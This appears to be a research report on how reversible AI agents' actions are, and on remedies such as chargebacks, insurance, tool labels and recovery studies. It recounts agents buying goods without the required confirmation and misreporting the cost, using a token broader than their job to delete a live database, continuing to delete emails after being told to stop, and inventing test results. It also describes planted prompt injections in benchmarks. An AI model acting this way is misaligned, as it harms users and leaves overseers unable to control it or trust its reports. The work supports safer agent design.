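In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler logged in to grocery delivery services so it could search, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen without the confirmation it was supposed to request.

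The eggs cost $13.19. The rest of the $31.43 was a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the total as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase a few minutes later from an alert on the credit card app.

Fowler's article doesn't describe a dispute, but these were the main possible routes:

| Route | Main obstacle | Who pays if it succeeds |
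|---|---|---|
| Cancel the order | Very little time | Possibly nobody, if the shopper hasn't started |
| Dispute it as unauthorised | Operator was logged in, and Fowler received the eggs | Usually the merchant, sometimes the issuer |
| Dispute it as "not accepted" | Fowler must refuse the eggs or otherwise show non-acceptance | The merchant |
| Bring a claim about the goods against the issuer | Federal law generally requires a purchase over $50 | The issuer at first, then usually the merchant |
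| Cancel under section 10 of the UETA | The error was Operator's, and Instacart had a checkout screen | The merchant |
| Withdraw under EU law, had Fowler lived there | Fresh food, and a delivery already made | The merchant |
| Claim against OpenAI | The effort far exceeds $31, and the terms of service may limit the claim | OpenAI |

Fowler asked Operator to find eggs, but it bought them without his permission, and OpenAI admitted the mistake. The CFPB's comment on credit cards makes cardholders liable when they authorise someone to make transactions and that person exceeds the authority, but Fowler had granted none. He would have been in a weaker position with a debit card, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer in US federal regulations excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code.

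Even under the credit card rules, the merchant could argue that the payment was authorised. The agent was logged in to Fowler's account and so looked authorised, which may be enough for "apparent authority". Fowler had also told Operator, on the first site, that it could add more eggs to check the final price. And a payment counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder receives no benefit from it, whereas Fowler received the eggs.

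If Fowler won on this ground, the $50 limit alone would not help, because the cardholder still pays the first $50 and the whole bill was less than that. Fowler would have to rely on the CFPB's rule for online orders or the network's zero-liability policy to get everything back.

Refusing the eggs at the door looks like the better legal option once it is too late to cancel. It avoids most of the argument about authority, although the merchant may object to refunding the $18.24 not spent on eggs, since the courier has already made the trip. The loss would then fall on a merchant that received a normal order and did nothing wrong, while OpenAI, which could have prevented the purchase, would pay nothing.

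PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That seems the better rule for a case like this, because only the provider can add the missing confirmation. The rule is less convincing when the user's instruction was vague. A provider that had to refund every disappointing purchase would also attract the same kind of false claims that merchants already face. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that users who dislike an agent's choice of flight or hotel will turn to returns and chargebacks.

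### How far the model transfers

Chargebacks depend on an intermediary that can take money back, deadlines that everyone knows, and a loss that can be measured in money. Few of an agent's actions other than payments meet all three conditions.

The credit agency is the intermediary for the energy customer's default report, but it generally needs the company's permission to act, while a card issuer can act without the merchant's agreement. Credit agencies could do the same by suppressing a disputed entry until the company sends evidence. US law already has a narrow rule of this kind. If a cardholder properly withholds payment in a dispute over goods, the CFPB's credit card rules forbid the issuer from reporting the amount as delinquent until the dispute is settled, although it may report it as disputed.

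Payment law also has a useful rule for slow investigations. Under Regulation E, a bank normally has 10 business days to investigate an error, but it can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credits the customer. A gym or a cloud storage company could follow the same timetable, because it controls the disputed place or files as a bank controls the money.

Pricing the loss is harder. Wang and colleagues describe how a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared while Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a user's desktop. If no copy had existed, refunding the subscription would have done almost nothing to make up for the loss. A leaked secret is also hard to price, because the harm may emerge only years later.

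### Insurance and deposits

If nobody can recover a payment from its recipient, money set aside beforehand can cover the loss. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal that borrows from escrow and insurance. Customers need this protection because, as Hua and colleagues note, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at 12 months of fees, with exceptions. A firm that pays $30 a month could therefore recover only $360 for a lost database.

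One proposed design has the provider deposit money behind specific promises, and it also addresses the problem of evidence. The harness signs a fingerprint of the log after every recorded action and sends it to the user, so the provider can't change the log later without being detected. A user who makes a claim posts a bond and loses it if the claim fails. If the provider doesn't produce a matching log within three days, the user wins.

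This would work for the egg purchase, because a promise never to pay without approval is easy to check. The log would show a payment but no approval. Across three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness recorded permissions and important actions in a structured form. It also wrongly reported violations in about 7% of cases. The system would probably miss the energy agent's mistake, because the agent broke no rule that the program could check.

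The payout is fixed in advance, so it may be much larger or smaller than the loss. The deposit can also run out. In one of the paper's examples, a provider sets aside 1 ETH, a unit of cryptocurrency, and pays 0.1 ETH per claim. Ten successful claims would empty the deposit, and a faulty update could easily affect thousands of users on the same day. Later claimants would have to wait for the provider to refill it.

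Ordinary insurance spreads such losses over many providers. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $40, cover costs at least 4 cents per purchase, plus the insurer's expenses. But insurers need reliable figures for how often agents fail, and they would have to prepare for many claims at once, because several providers might use the same faulty model. They would also need to charge careless providers more, or cover would weaken providers' incentive to prevent mistakes.

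Under Hua and colleagues' design, only someone involved in the session and registered as its claimant can file a claim, so the gym member who lost a place on the waitlist would get nothing. Car insurance covers people the driver injures, even though they have no contract with the insurer. Similar insurance for agents could compensate the gym member if someone told them about the cancellation and the insurer could put a price on the lost place.

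## Whether irreversible actions can be recognised in advance

A harness that stages or confirms only some actions has to choose which ones before anyone knows how they will turn out. If the energy company's harness treats a default report as reversible, it sends the report to the credit agency without asking a clerk. If it treats every file edit as irreversible, the clerk gets hundreds of questions and stops reading them. Misclassifying an action means using the wrong value for *r*, the recoverable share of the loss, in the formula for when to ask a person.

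*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates by simulation how much an action's class matters. Each simulated task had 20 actions, and about one action in seven was irreversible. The system could run an action at once, recheck it, try a reversible change in a sandbox, or send a serious irreversible action to a person. With these options, 7.0% of tasks included a harmful failure. When the system could only recheck actions, with the same amount of computing, 15.5% did.

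The real gap could be much smaller. The researchers assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of errors, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The simulated system also received noisy estimates of error and harm but, according to its description, always had the true class of each action, which real systems have to work out.

### From planning problems to open-ended tools

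Classical planning is a branch of AI in which a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. As Kang and colleagues recount, planning researchers call an action *a* reversible if some sequence of actions π brings back the state *s* that existed before it:

π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

Undoing an action may take many steps, but a planner can search for those steps because it has a complete list of actions and their effects.

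Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, often have no such list, so researchers trained them to estimate reversibility. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to return to the starting state as well as to do the task, so that they could avoid states they couldn't reliably return from. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. An agent that smashes a vase, for instance, can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two observations comes first. If vases are always whole first and broken later, breaking one probably can't be undone.

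An agent in a simulator can break vases repeatedly to learn which actions are irreversible, but the energy agent can't send a thousand default reports to find out which ones the credit agency will withdraw. Its actions also don't come from a fixed list, because a single tool may run any command the model writes, and the company can connect new tools at any time. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

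### What tools declare about themselves

Many of these tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The service runs an MCP server, which lists its tools and can attach four hints to each. The protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), sets them out:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
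|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but a server can label a tool read-only and then delete files with it. Under the protocol, applications are therefore not supposed to rely on hints from servers they have no reason to trust. While the hints were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it can't trust. The designers left that decision to each application's developers.

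In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), servers provided no hints for 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools. About two thirds set the destructive hint, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% had a usable destructive hint. None of the four hints covers compensation, so a tool has no standard way to declare that a booking can be cancelled for a fee.

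Applications also make little use of the hints they receive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the code of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive did not affect whether the user was asked for confirmation.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a more detailed label, with a suggested rule for each class. The examples come from their registry of real tools:

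| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Viewing the changes staged in Git | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Making a Git commit | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
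| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Running a database command that changes data | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The released software is simpler than the table. By default, it asks about R2, R3 and R4 and leaves the other two to the harness's own rules.

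The classes measure how well someone can recover from an action, not how much harm it does. The energy agent's email and its default report would both be R4 because each deliberately sends content to an outsider, but the default report could stop the customer from getting a mortgage.

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Waghmare and Sufi, who drafted it with AI assistance, put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in R1 to R3. They then converted the tools' own hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that deal with outside systems became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints produces R2.

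Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 (25%) had hints that put them in a different class from the registry's. The hints were stricter for 85 of them and more lenient for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would affect whether the user is asked a question. For 20 of those, the hints would allow an action that the registry would stop. Ten tools were read-only according to their hints but irreversible according to the registry. The researchers did not run all these tools, so either classification could be wrong.

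Sufi also reviewed 150 of the registry's tools, rated 148 and gave 75 of them (51%) the same class as the registry. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the middle classes. The sample overrepresented the middle classes because it deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and those are rare. If the same rates held across the whole registry, about 74% of ratings would match.

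The disagreement over R1 matters most in practice, because R1 actions trigger no prompt from the software itself. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, Sufi put one in R1 and 30 in a stricter class. Some disputes were about whether to count incidental notifications to outsiders, and others were about who could carry out the recovery. Sufi's ratings were not an independent check, since Sufi is one of the registry's two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat 51% as a measure of accuracy.

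### Why a tool's name is not enough

A database tool can count customer records or delete them, depending on the command it receives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore first assign each tool the class of its broadest effect, and lower the class only when the arguments match a narrow, known form. Anything unrecognised counts as R4. The rules have to be strict because even a command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call a function that changes something. During the review, an AI suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

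A tool call with the same arguments can also have different consequences depending on what else exists, such as a backup. Zhai and colleagues list deleting a file as the exact inverse of creating one, which makes it part of a reversible pair, but they list deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. Both examples are right, but a harness can't distinguish them from the words "delete file".

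Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who has seen its result, because cancelling the action doesn't undo what others did in response. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation, such as when a company withdraws an offer that a supplier has already acted on.

An action can become harder to reverse as time passes. In workshops for *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), experts pointed out that some messaging apps let users retract a message for only about two minutes. An online order is easy to cancel before it ships, but after that the buyer has to send the goods back. A harness that assigns "place order" a single, fixed class can't capture this change, but it could record a deadline along with the class.

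Finally, several acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Data leaks can happen in the same way, as with the API key that Cordon traces from the logs to an outgoing message.

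### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard for leaks of this kind. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every later call that could send data out, unless the call's destinations are on an approved list. To test the guard, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and checked where it would have paused the agent. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained planted hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

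| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change (read/write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard stopped 11 more attacks than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests. But the last row shows that all 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This precaution is reasonable, because an agent can give away a password by requesting a web address that contains it. Still, a company could add the precaution to a simple read/write rule without adopting five classes.

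The classes also did not reduce the number of questions, contrary to Waghmare and Sufi's hypothesis. The guard would have asked about 1.6 questions per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question.

Waghmare and Sufi add several caveats. Every run used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old. The benchmarks' tools are not in the registry, so the researchers classified 106 of them by hand. Nobody was actually asked to approve an action, and a refusal might have changed everything the agent did next. The replay therefore shows where the rules would have paused these runs, but not how much harm the rules would prevent in use.

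### POLAR: no action without a way back

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, revives the planners' approach. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, and it blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. A person first writes down, for each tool, what can undo it and how confident they are in that. POLAR then works as follows:

1. It rebuilds a picture of the current state from the database and the agent's completed calls.
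2. It looks up ways to undo the proposed call and checks any conditions against that picture.
3. It gives each undo step a score φ between 0 and 1.
4. It allows the call if the weakest step scores at least 0.80.

The score for a whole undo sequence π is therefore:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), for every step *u* in π

An exact inverse scores *w*, the writer's confidence in it. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where loss is whatever the compensation can't put right, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses up an irreplaceable resource or sends something outside scores 0.

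Suppose the energy company gives its refund a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The refund then scores 0.855, so POLAR would let the agent charge the £40. Reopening the account might score 1, so POLAR would allow the closure too. The email and the default report would each score 0, and POLAR would block them. Blocking them would have prevented the worst of the damage to the customer, but POLAR would also block a default report on someone who really hadn't paid.

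POLAR showed the same weakness in tests. On the customer-service tasks that Kang and colleagues also used for their registry of compensations, it raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On the airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two stronger ones. On the retail tasks, it lowered the score of Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on the airline tasks, from 0.383 to 0.173. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may well have asked for.

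The airline gains may not come from the search. In separate runs with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues set POLAR to accept only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents presumably made so many bad changes that blocking almost everything was an improvement.

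POLAR also never runs the undo sequences it finds, so a sequence that looks sound may fail when needed. If whoever wrote the rules forgot that a tool also notifies an outsider, POLAR could approve a call that nobody can undo. Its advantage is that it gives a reason for each refusal, such as "no way found to restore the original booking", which people can inspect and correct.

### Asking a language model to judge

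A language model can assess an unfamiliar tool without anyone first writing rules for that tool, but early results were poor. In 2024 Zhang, Schoop and colleagues gave five models recorded actions from phone apps and asked them to choose among five kinds of reversibility, such as "instantly reversible" or "multiple steps required". The models answered correctly 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-4 also rated clearing an empty calculator history as having significant impact.

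People found the task difficult too. The first two trained annotators to label each action agreed on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time, and a third annotator decided the remaining cases. With this much disagreement, a model's answer that was marked wrong may be as defensible as the official label.

Newer models do better on the simpler question of whether a tool is destructive. Yao and colleagues counted an MCP tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon judged each tool from its code, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 tools and felt sure about 56. The models agreed with them on 51 of those 56, and called the other five destructive when the people considered them reversible or harmless.

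These results are encouraging, and the errors were on the safe side. But the models had the tools' source code, which a harness connecting to someone else's server usually lacks. They also judged each tool by the worst it could do, so a file tool that can delete anything counts as destructive even when the agent is about to delete a temporary file.

False alarms matter because irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or 80 in every 10,000. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of irreversible actions and 95% of reversible ones. It would flag 76 of the 80 irreversible actions, but also 496 of the 9,920 reversible ones. The user would be asked about 572 actions, only 13% of them irreversible.

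A model that can recognise an irreversible step may still not think to look for one. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this with puzzles in which an agent reads records and can then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

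For the three newer models that fell into the trap, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. This suggests that a harness should prompt the model to consider reversibility at each risky call, instead of relying on one instruction at the start. Ordinary software has milder versions of the trap, such as a link that expires once someone opens it.

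### Three verdicts on one deletion

Suppose the energy company's agent is clearing space on a shared drive and is about to delete a folder of scanned customer letters. The company backs up the drive every night, but this morning a clerk added 40 scans and shredded the originals, so nobody could recover those 40 after the deletion.

| Method | Likely verdict | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Deletion is irreversible, so ask | It asks just as readily about a folder of temporary files |
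| Inverse search | A backup can restore the folder, so proceed | Its rule checks that a backup exists, but not whether the backup is newer than the files |
| Model judgement | Depends on what the model looks at | It may notice this morning's dates, or assume that the backup covers everything |

The fixed label gives the right answer here but leads to many needless questions. Inverse search could also give the right answer, and do so consistently, if someone changed its rule to compare dates. Only the model might detect the problem without anyone having anticipated it, but its answer may vary from one run to the next.

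The harness could avoid having to judge whether deleting a folder is reversible by copying the folder first. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployment to treat an action on private files as R1 if the harness confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. If the copy fails, the stricter class applies. Checking whether a copy succeeded is much easier than checking whether a deletion is reversible, but this works only for things the harness can copy. In the replay, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified, which removed only one approval request from the harmless runs.

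### An experiment that would settle it

No published test has compared the three methods on the same calls and then checked the verdicts by trying to undo the results. Such a test could work like this:

1. Collect several thousand real tool calls with their full arguments. Deletions, messages and payments should make up a large share, since a random sample would contain too few irreversible actions.
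2. Recreate each call in a copy of the system it came from, in several versions. Some would have a recent backup and others an old one or none. In some, a colleague would edit the data afterwards or an outsider would read it.
3. Give every method the same information and record its verdict before the call runs.
4. Run the call. After an hour in some versions and a month in others, have someone with ordinary staff permissions try to recover from it. People in the position of those affected, not the company, should judge whether any compensation is acceptable.
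5. Compare how many unrecoverable actions each method missed when all of them were allowed the same number of questions.

The comparison should include a rule that requires confirmation before every change, to show whether using five classes is worth the extra effort. It should also include a gate that blocks calls at random, to show whether POLAR's search has any benefit beyond blocking calls. Sufi's review differed from the registry mostly in the middle classes, so the comparison should also test a combination in which fixed labels handle the clear cases and a model assesses only the rest.

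A laboratory copy can't reproduce how a real lender or supplier reacts to a mistake. To measure that, companies would have to assign teams at random to different methods of recognising irreversible actions, then count losses, finished tasks and questions from the agents over several months. If no method missed fewer unrecoverable actions than the rule of asking before every change, companies would do better to spend the money on backups and cancellation periods, which make more actions reversible.

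## How often agent failures can be recovered

The case for letting agents act without asking depends on people being able to repair most of what goes wrong. Nobody has published the figure that would settle the matter, which is the share of agents' mistakes that people undo or make good. Researchers have instead counted irreversible actions, complaints about lost files, attempts to use recovery features, and deliberate tests on databases. The share that nobody could put right ranges from under 1% to 40%, depending on what they counted.

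### Irreversible actions among a million tool calls

The lowest figure is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. Anthropic based this on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, so the estimate amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls.

One in 125 sounds rare, but a single task can take hundreds of calls. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance that a 200-call task included at least one would be:

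1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

Real calls are unlikely to be independent. An agent that answers customers' emails may send one every few calls, while an agent that tidies code may send none all week. A 200-call task contains 1.6 irreversible calls on average, but that would also be true if 10% of tasks contained 16 each and the rest contained none. Anthropic can't tell how strongly irreversible calls cluster, because it looked at each call in isolation and has no reliable way to link its customers' calls into sessions.

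Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample, and a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times. A support agent that looks up an order and emails the customer counts for much less, even though a far larger share of its actions is irreversible.

Claude labelled the calls. It could see the context of each one but not the customer's wider systems, so it often couldn't have known whether a deleted file had a backup. Some of the calls probably came from tests with no real consequences. The results also depend on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would count as compensable.

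More importantly, the 0.8% is a share of actions, not of failures. Most emails to customers are presumably correct and don't need to be recalled. A mistaken edit to a file looks reversible, but it can't be undone if nobody kept a copy of the old text. The energy agent's closure of the account would probably fall among the other 99.2%, since a clerk can set the status back to "open", but the closure still started the customer's troubles.

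### What users report after something goes wrong

Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, started from failures. They assessed the impact of 207 of their 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that revealed whether the user could recover, the results were:

- 40% were unrecoverable, made up of 23% with total loss of the data and 17% with partial loss, such as work not yet saved in Git;
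- 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups;
- 31% were easy to recover, for instance with one Git command.

The percentages exclude reports that didn't mention recovery. The 207 also include 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent, so some of the harm may never have happened to a real user. Leaked secrets were involved in 17% of the cases. Zhong and colleagues treat a password leak as irreversible, but the owner can usually change the password before anyone uses it, and many people would consider that an acceptable repair.

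Their reports also help explain why recovery fails. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% found out only later, when a backup might already have expired, and 8% were still unaware when somebody else reported the problem.

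Hapuarachchi surveyed how well recovery features work when people use them and found 128 reports of such use across 38 harnesses and similar systems. The feature fully recovered the run in 19 reports, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, while the other 10 were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the run in one of 15 reports, which include the Aider and Kilo Code failures described earlier. Resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27.

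Logs worked better, with full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no outright failures. A log doesn't restore anything by itself, but it shows the user what the agent did, and the user can often then repair the damage by hand. None of the 38 harnesses offered compensation for effects in outside systems. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, undo some of their own internal changes when a later step fails, but this would not refund a £40 payment.

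These results are poor, but they don't mean that 85% of recoveries fall short. In 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was issues on GitHub, where programmers report faults, and someone whose undo command worked has no reason to post one. The survey also recorded one result per feature per system, so a harness with a million users counts the same as one with a thousand. Some failures were only a nuisance, such as a session that resumed without its settings. Hapuarachchi also discloses being a co-author of RAC, the compensation system, but others can easily check that everyday harnesses lack compensation.

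The lowest figure based on incidents comes from Wang and colleagues, who found "no effective repair" in 42 of 695 incidents (6%). Much of their collection, which goes back to 2016, has little to do with tool calls. It includes chatbots that gave false information and a smart speaker that played loud music at two in the morning. In 453 of the incidents, a person was directing the system step by step, and 22 of these (5%) had no effective repair. The problem in those 22 was most often something the system had written, such as a false claim about a journalist. The other 242 incidents involved systems that acted largely alone, and 20 of these (8%) had no effective repair. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the difference, because journalists selected the cases and the sample is not random.

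### Three databases that came back

The best-known losses ended better than these figures suggest. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three of them.

The first is the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, described earlier. It happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

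In February 2026 a coding agent was helping to move the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services according to a written record of what exists. The record was out of date, and when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the command deleted the live database on Amazon's servers, along with Amazon's automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later because Amazon's support staff had a snapshot that customers can't see.

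PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database in April 2026. An agent running in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a login failed. It searched other files, found an access token with far broader permissions than the job needed, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held both the live database and its backups. All this took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Railway recovered the data from its own separate backups and then changed its system to delay such deletions.

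In each case the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both had backups, but one command could delete them along with the database. William Baude's lecture notes similarly survived in Dropbox.

Relying on this kind of rescue would be a mistake. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS depended on copies they didn't control, and a smaller customer, or one with a less helpful provider, might not have got its data back. Failures counted as "recovered" also vary widely in how much disruption they cause, and DataTalks.Club spent a day without its data.

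### Losses that nobody reversed

Other users had no second copy. Wang and colleagues describe someone who asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear one project's temporary files. The agent ran a command that bypassed the recycle bin and deleted an entire drive partition, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent started deleting emails without asking and continued when Yue tried to stop it from a phone. By the time Yue reached the computer and shut the program down, more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

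A larger loss came to light in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge*. According to sources who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet, an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the finished edit of the season. The backup system had failed, so nobody could recover the months of editing. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the whole season again.

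The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be true, because people decide what an agent may delete and whether anyone tests the backups. The case is also hard to classify. The lost edit was not restored, but the producers can make another from the footage at considerable cost. One researcher might therefore record a partial loss, and another a recovery that took substantial effort.

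### The same mistakes on different databases

We can't tell from individual cases whether the severity of the damage depended on the agent or the system around it. Kaya and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving agents the same jobs on different databases. They published their hypotheses and main measure in October 2026, before the main trials.

The researchers created data for an imaginary shop, with a production area for live records and a staging area for tests, and marked every fiftieth record in each production data set as protected. A trial counted as a lasting loss if a protected record disappeared or changed in a way the task didn't call for, and the database's own recovery features couldn't restore it. Software compared the data before and after each trial, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account.

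The agents ran on four small models, with about 8 to 12 billion parameters each. They could send commands to the database, list its contents and write a final report, and they had at most 15 turns. There were 12 tasks, each in three wordings, and every model attempted each version three times, for 432 trials per database. Four tasks were routine. The other eight contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the agent had to free up disk space. In another, it had to clean out the staging area, and in a third, it had to summarise support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders.

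These are the results when the agent had the login that the database's own quick-start guide provides, usually with full administrator rights, and nobody had set up a backup:

| Database | Trials that damaged protected records | Still lost after recovery | Of these, trials that lost original records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |
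| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |

Lasting loss ranged from none of the 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. (For ClickHouse the total is 431, because Kaya and colleagues left out one trial they couldn't reproduce exactly.) Agents damaged protected records slightly more often on Cassandra than on PostgreSQL, but the records could be recovered because Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, so it could restore tables that agents had deleted but not rows they had removed from a table.

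The good results for these two databases come from recovery attempts that Kaya and colleagues added after seeing the first results of their original trials, which had included none. They replayed the agents' commands and tried to recover within seconds. A user who noticed a missing ClickHouse table only after a lunch break would be too late to recover it.

### How the test setup shaped the losses

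Several choices in the experiment raised or lowered these numbers, and Kaya and colleagues are open about them.

MySQL keeps a log of every change by default, and replaying that log can rebuild a database. The log was useless in the experiment because the researchers had loaded the shop's data with logging switched off and cleared the log before each trial. On a real server with a log going back to the database's creation, some of the 66 losses might have been recoverable.

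Valkey stores data in numbered databases, and every new connection starts in number 0. The researchers put the live data in number 0 and the test data in number 1, and told the agent which was which. In 23 of the 57 losses in Valkey, the agent was trying to delete the test data but didn't switch to number 1, so it deleted the live data instead. Swapping the two numbers would have prevented those losses. In another 15, the agent used a command that empties every database, so swapping them would not have helped.

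Of the 392 losses, 215 affected only a backup copy of the orders table, stored in the same database as the original. In 154 of these, the agent was following instructions to remove everything except five named tables. In the other 61, it deleted the copy to save disk space. These trials, which the last column of the table leaves out, did no immediate harm to the shop, but a company that doesn't know its backup is gone will find out when it needs it.

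The models also used some databases much better than others. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, they completed only 8% to 26% of the routine tasks, often because they wrote commands in the wrong language. They lost few original records on MongoDB, perhaps only because they couldn't use it well. But lack of skill didn't prevent losses on Valkey, where a one-word command can erase everything.

The choice of model affected the rate of lasting loss about as much as the choice of database did, with rates ranging from 3.0% of trials with one model to 16.8% with another. Repeating a trial nearly always gave the same outcome, so the 432 trials on each database provide much less information than 432 separate tests would. A gap of a few percentage points between two databases is therefore little evidence of a real difference.

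### Backups did more than permissions

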